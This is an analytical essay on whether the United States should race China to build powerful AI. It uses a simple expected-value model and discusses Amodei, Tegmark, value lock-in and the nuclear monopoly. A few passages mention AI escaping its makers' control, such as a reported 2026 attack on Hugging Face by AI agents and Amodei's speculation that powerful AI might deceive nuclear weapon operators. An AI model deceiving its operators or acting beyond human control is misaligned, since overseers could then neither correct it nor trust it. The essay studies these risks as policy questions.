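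## When would racing be worth its risks?

Racing is better if a rival's victory would be almost as bad as losing control of AI and slowing down would make that victory much more likely. Slowing down is better if it would make AI much safer without giving up much of the lead.

### A simple comparison

Suppose a country cares about three possible outcomes. It builds very powerful AI first and stays in control of it, which is worth 1. A rival does the same, which is worth *r*. Or whoever comes first loses control of the AI, which is worth 0. Let *p* be the country's chance of coming first and *m* the chance of losing control, whoever wins. The expected value is then

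(1 − *m*) × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*).

Racing raises *m*, because hurried developers take fewer precautions, and slowing down lowers *p*, because the rival may catch up. Suppose racing means *p* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.2, while slowing down means *p* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.1. If the value of a rival's victory, *r*, is 0.2, racing scores 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.736 and slowing down scores 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.684, so racing is better. If *r* is 0.8, racing scores 0.784 and slowing down scores 0.846, so slowing down is better. The two tie when *r* is about 0.47. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

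The formula also assumes that the rival would be exactly as careful. Amodei disagrees. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, he predicts that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". If *n* is the rival's own chance of losing control, the expected value becomes

*p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *n*) × *r*.

If *n* is 0.4, the point where racing and slowing down tie rises to *r* = 0.75. If *n* is above 0.55, racing is better even for someone who doesn't care which country wins, because the rival is so likely to lose control. But *n* may depend on what the United States does. If American racing makes Chinese developers hurry too, *n* might be 0.4 when the United States races and 0.2 when it slows down, and the tie falls back to *r* = 0.5.

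| Change to the example | Slowing down is better when *r* is above |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.47 |
| Slowing down leaves an 80% chance of coming first | 0 |
| Slowing down leaves a 50% chance of coming first | 0.73 |
| Slowing down cuts the risk of losing control only to 15% | 0.71 |
| Slowing down cuts that risk to 5% | 0.27 |
| The rival's risk is 40% whatever one does | 0.75 |
| The rival's risk is 40% if one races, 20% if one slows down | 0.50 |

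Whether racing is worth its risks depends heavily on how much slowing down would lower the chance of coming first. If it would lower that chance by only ten percentage points, slowing down is better for anyone who would prefer a rival's victory to losing control. Judging by the estimates of computing power, a moderate slowdown might lower it by about that much, while a complete stop for a year would lower it much more.

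It also isn't clear that China would be the more careless side. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, so it has a strong reason to stop any AI that it can't control, and it already watches China's AI companies closely. It has sometimes put other goals ahead of speed, for example by steering companies towards Chinese chips when Washington was willing to sell them better ones. But Chinese developers seem to put less work into safety than American ones. Officials in authoritarian states also tend to hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl, and engineers there can't take a dangerous fault to the press as easily as American engineers can.

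### How bad would a Chinese victory be?

Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z invests in AI, has called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, so he must put *r* close to zero.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei explains why racing might be worth its risks. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and soldiers or police officers sometimes refuse, but an AI system might never do so. Amodei worries about swarms of armed drones that could follow every citizen, and about AI that reads all of a country's messages and lists everyone who disagrees with the government. He also fears personal assistants that spend years learning how to change their users' opinions, and AI that plans strategy better than any general. China worries him most because it has the second-best AI in the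 world, an autocratic government, and a surveillance state that has already used AI to repress the Uyghurs.

The claim about surveillance is more believable than the one about mass persuasion. Facial recognition already seems to reduce protest in China, so better surveillance would probably help the Communist Party further. Mass persuasion on the scale Amodei describes would need AI far more influential than today's chatbots, whose effect on opinions mostly fades within months.

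Critics reply that a government can oppress its own people without wanting to rule everyone else. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, describes Amodei as having a "childlike, Manichean view of the world" in which democracies fight autocracies. The difference between repression at home and domination abroad matters because *r* is a comparison between a world where China comes first and one where America does, and much of the repression inside China would happen in both. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there. An American victory would help Chinese citizens only if the United States then used its power to restrain their government. Amodei hopes a coalition of democracies would do so, but Washington might well decide it had no reason to take the risk.

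The other way to argue for a higher *r* is to doubt that an American victory deserves a full 1. A president with AI that nobody else could match might use it to stay in office or punish critics. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most serious threat, because their safeguards against such abuse depend partly on needing many people's cooperation. If an American victory were worth only 0.6 and a Chinese one 0.2, *r* would be 0.33. Racing would still be the better choice in the original example, but *r* would be much closer to the value at which the two options tie.

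Elections, independent courts and a free press are good reasons to prefer the American system, even for someone who dislikes the current administration, because they give citizens some chance of correcting a mistake. This advantage matters most if the winner of the race gets lasting power, but it matters less if the country's leaders can use the same AI to escape those checks.

People in Beijing make the same calculation with the countries reversed. KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back others, and that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". If each government thinks the other's victory would be worth almost nothing, each has a reason to race. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*,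 agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks describing the situation so adversarially makes good outcomes less likely.

### Whose victory would it be?

The calculation gives a value of 1 to "one's own" success, but an American government, an American company and the American public may want different things from AI.

The government and Anthropic fought openly over this in February 2026. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and a partnership with Palantir, a defence and data company. Anthropic let the military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that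 an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Anthropic went to court.

Each side had a reasonable point. Voters choose the government, not Amodei, so it is odd for a company to decide how the army may fight. But the restriction on surveillance protected citizens from their own government, which the law may not do well enough. Amodei argues that officials could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the Constitution, and that AI could now sort through the recordings to work out who is loyal. He wants new laws against this. His general rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

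The quarrel also complicates the idea that AI carries its makers' values. The values that win are those of whichever administration holds office if the government can force a company to drop its limits, and those of a few executives if it can't. Amodei lists AI companies themselves as a threat, since they could use their products to manipulate millions of customers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a similar tension in his June 2026 essay, which treats the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible tyrant.

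Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. A company in that position may sincerely want safety and still choose a pace that suits its business.

The American public seems less enthusiastic than its government or its AI companies. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* cites a Pew survey in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which three in four said AI companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm. These results suggest that many Americans would put *m* higher than the people taking the risk for them. They don't show that Americans would accept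 a Chinese lead, because someone can distrust OpenAI but fear Beijing more.

Most people live in neither the United States nor China but would still share the consequences of a race between them. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026), Vashistha argues that they deserve a say in what AI is for and how it is governed. The United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China received 10%, and the rest of the world received 18%, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). Three-quarters of the researchers who published at a leading AI conference in 2025 worked for American or Chinese employers.

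Suppose someone in Kenya values an American victory at 0.7 and a Chinese one at 0.5. With the original chances, American racing is worth 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.544 to her, and an American slowdown is worth 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.576. She would prefer the United States to slow down even though she would rather it won. Someone in Taiwan might value a Chinese victory at close to zero and want America to race. So people in the rest of the world don't all have the same interest, but those who see little difference between the two powers gain little from the race and face the same risk of accidents.

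China has tried to appeal to such people. In July, Xi said that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation", according to Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony*. A Kenyan official could reasonably ask who would lead that cooperation.

### Would the first country stay in control?

A rival's victory is much less frightening if others can catch up later, but formal models sometimes assume that they can't. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, for example, models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all mental work at least as well as people. It sets the payoff for coming second at about zero, on the grounds that the first country would use its AGI to pull ahead in everything from research to weapons. Most of the case for racing comes from that assumption, which is made before the analysis begins.

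Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to build AGI would necessarily gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one side dominate the world. They also point out that a race needs a finish line, which is why people don't talk about a race for GDP. If AI brings only large, gradual gains, the country that comes second loses some money and influence but can keep going.

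Suppose a decisive Chinese victory is worth 0.1, and a temporary Chinese lead is worth 0.9. If there is an 80% chance that coming first is decisive, then *r* = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and racing is better in the original example. If the chance is 20%, *r* is 0.74 and slowing down is better. The two are equally good when the chance is a little over half. Two people who fear the Communist Party equally can therefore disagree about racing because one expects AI to improve itself quickly and the other doesn't.

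The most extreme kind of lasting control is value lock-in, in which one set of values governs society and later generations cannot change it. Dictatorships have so far ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides, or a stronger country invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could prevent most of these endings, which could let one set of values last for millions of years.

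Their argument has three steps. First, AI could preserve values exactly. People disagree about what a dead founder or an old constitution meant, but a stored AI system could give its judgement on new cases, and copies kept in many places and used to correct each other's errors would keep it from decaying.

Second, an institution run by AI could keep following those values. Its working systems might drift as they learned, so it could regularly restart an original copy and ask what that copy would do. It could also let several copies vote. If five copies each had an independent 10% chance of drifting, the chance that at least three drifted would be under 1%. Voting helps less if all the copies drift the same way, which seems quite likely for systems that share a design and training.

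Third, an institution that already had unchallenged military and economic power could keep it. It could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing power, and it could store backups across the planet to survive disasters.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say this is feasible, not that it is likely. They also assume that developers solve alignment. If developers don't, AI might pursue aims nobody chose, but that risk is counted under *m* rather than *r*. The third step begins with an institution that already dominates the world, so the paper doesn't show that a country with a seven-month lead could reach that position. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century in history. But in *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls it one of the least secure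 parts of that case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

Even a small chance of lock-in could matter a great deal, because lock-in would affect so many future people. That is a reason to fear a Chinese victory and also to be careful about one's own. If Americans in 1800 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might never have ended. A country that wanted its victory to be worth 1 would have to let later generations change their minds.

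### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States has already been the first to build a weapon that looked decisive. When it dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, no other country had any, and many of the people who built them expected a lasting advantage. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Drexel thinks that it would have been catastrophic if America's enemies had got the bomb first, but that diplomacy did more than nuclear superiority to win the Cold War.

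Several things kept the US nuclear monopoly from becoming world domination. The United States had only 13 bombs in 1947, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet army. Its leaders were also unwilling to start another huge war to stop a rival from building its own. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project shortened the race by sending designs to Moscow, much as a stolen model could shorten the AI race.

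AI could differ on the first point. Unlike a bomb, a model can run in as many copies as a country's chips allow, and those copies might design the next model. Four years would also be an enormous lead at the current speed of AI progress. But power still depends on things that software alone can't supply. Bauschard points out that someone has to find minerals, build factories and train soldiers before a better model leads to a better army of drones. China has far more industrial robots than the United States, so a slightly weaker Chinese model might do more in a war.

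Nuclear weapons might also prevent domination, since a country facing conquest could threaten to use them. Amodei isn't sure this would work against very powerful AI. Such AI might find nuclear submarines, deceive the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also undermine a country so gradually that there was never a clear moment to retaliate. He admits that all of this may be impossible, but he doesn't want to rely on that.

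A rival that believed it was about to lose permanently might attack first. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that China might act against Taiwan or sabotage American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the main dangers of racing. The simple formula leaves out this risk. If racing added more than about a 7% chance of a war as bad as losing control, slowing down would be better even with *r* at 0.2. A bigger lead makes a slowdown safer in one way but could also make Beijing more desperate.

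### Amodei's coalition and Tegmark's reply

In October 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its chip supply, "scale quickly" and block its rivals' access to advanced hardware. It would then use AI to become militarily stronger, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually, he argued, even its enemies would be better off giving up the competition. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

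Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that no one could win such a race safely. He called it a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because he expected developers to build AGI before anyone knew how to control it, and both countries would then lose, whichever finished first. He also thought the coalition's haste would virtually guarantee that China raced too, and that both would cut corners.

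Tegmark thinks *m* in the formula is close to 1. Whether that favors slowing down depends on how much extra time would reduce the risk. If the risk were 90% however slowly a country went, racing would still have the higher expected value, though both values would be tiny. Cutting the risk from 90% to 80% doubles the chance of keeping control, while cutting it from 20% to 10% raises that chance by only an eighth. The more dangerous AGI is, the more a given reduction in risk is worth, and the less it matters who builds it first.

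A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement was over whether losing control was more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. That seems right but incomplete. Amodei takes both dangers seriously and wants democracies to be strong enough to deal with the threat of authoritarian rule, but Tegmark thinks their attempt to become that strong would lead to a loss of control.

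Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals, such as finding medicines or driving cars. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show that it was safe, just as jet engine makers must show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Governments would set these standards out of self-interest, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and then cooperate to make other countries follow them.

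The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents is evidence for his view that companies can build systems they don't reliably control. But his alternative would require regulators to decide where tool AI ends, which would be hard because customers use the same kind of agent as an ordinary tool for writing software. The plan also depends on China. If the United States stayed out and China went ahead, *p* would be 0, leaving only (1 − *n*) × *r*. With *n* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.2, that is 0.12, far worse than either racing or slowing down in the original example.

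Tegmark expects China to hold back because it would lose control too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related argument using a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of racing assume that each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these payoffs understate the danger of racing, and that one country's choice can change the other's. They accept that racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they don't think China is certain to. They would try to influence China through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence.

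An agreement could be worth more than either policy alone. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States might keep its 90% chance of coming first while the risk of losing control fell to 10%. With *r* at 0.2, the agreement would be worth 0.828, compared with 0.736 for racing. China would also benefit from the lower risk, but it would be agreeing to stay behind.

Amodei has moved partway towards Tegmark's position since 2024. He no longer wants to scale as quickly as possible, and he made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of his three steps for pacing AI.
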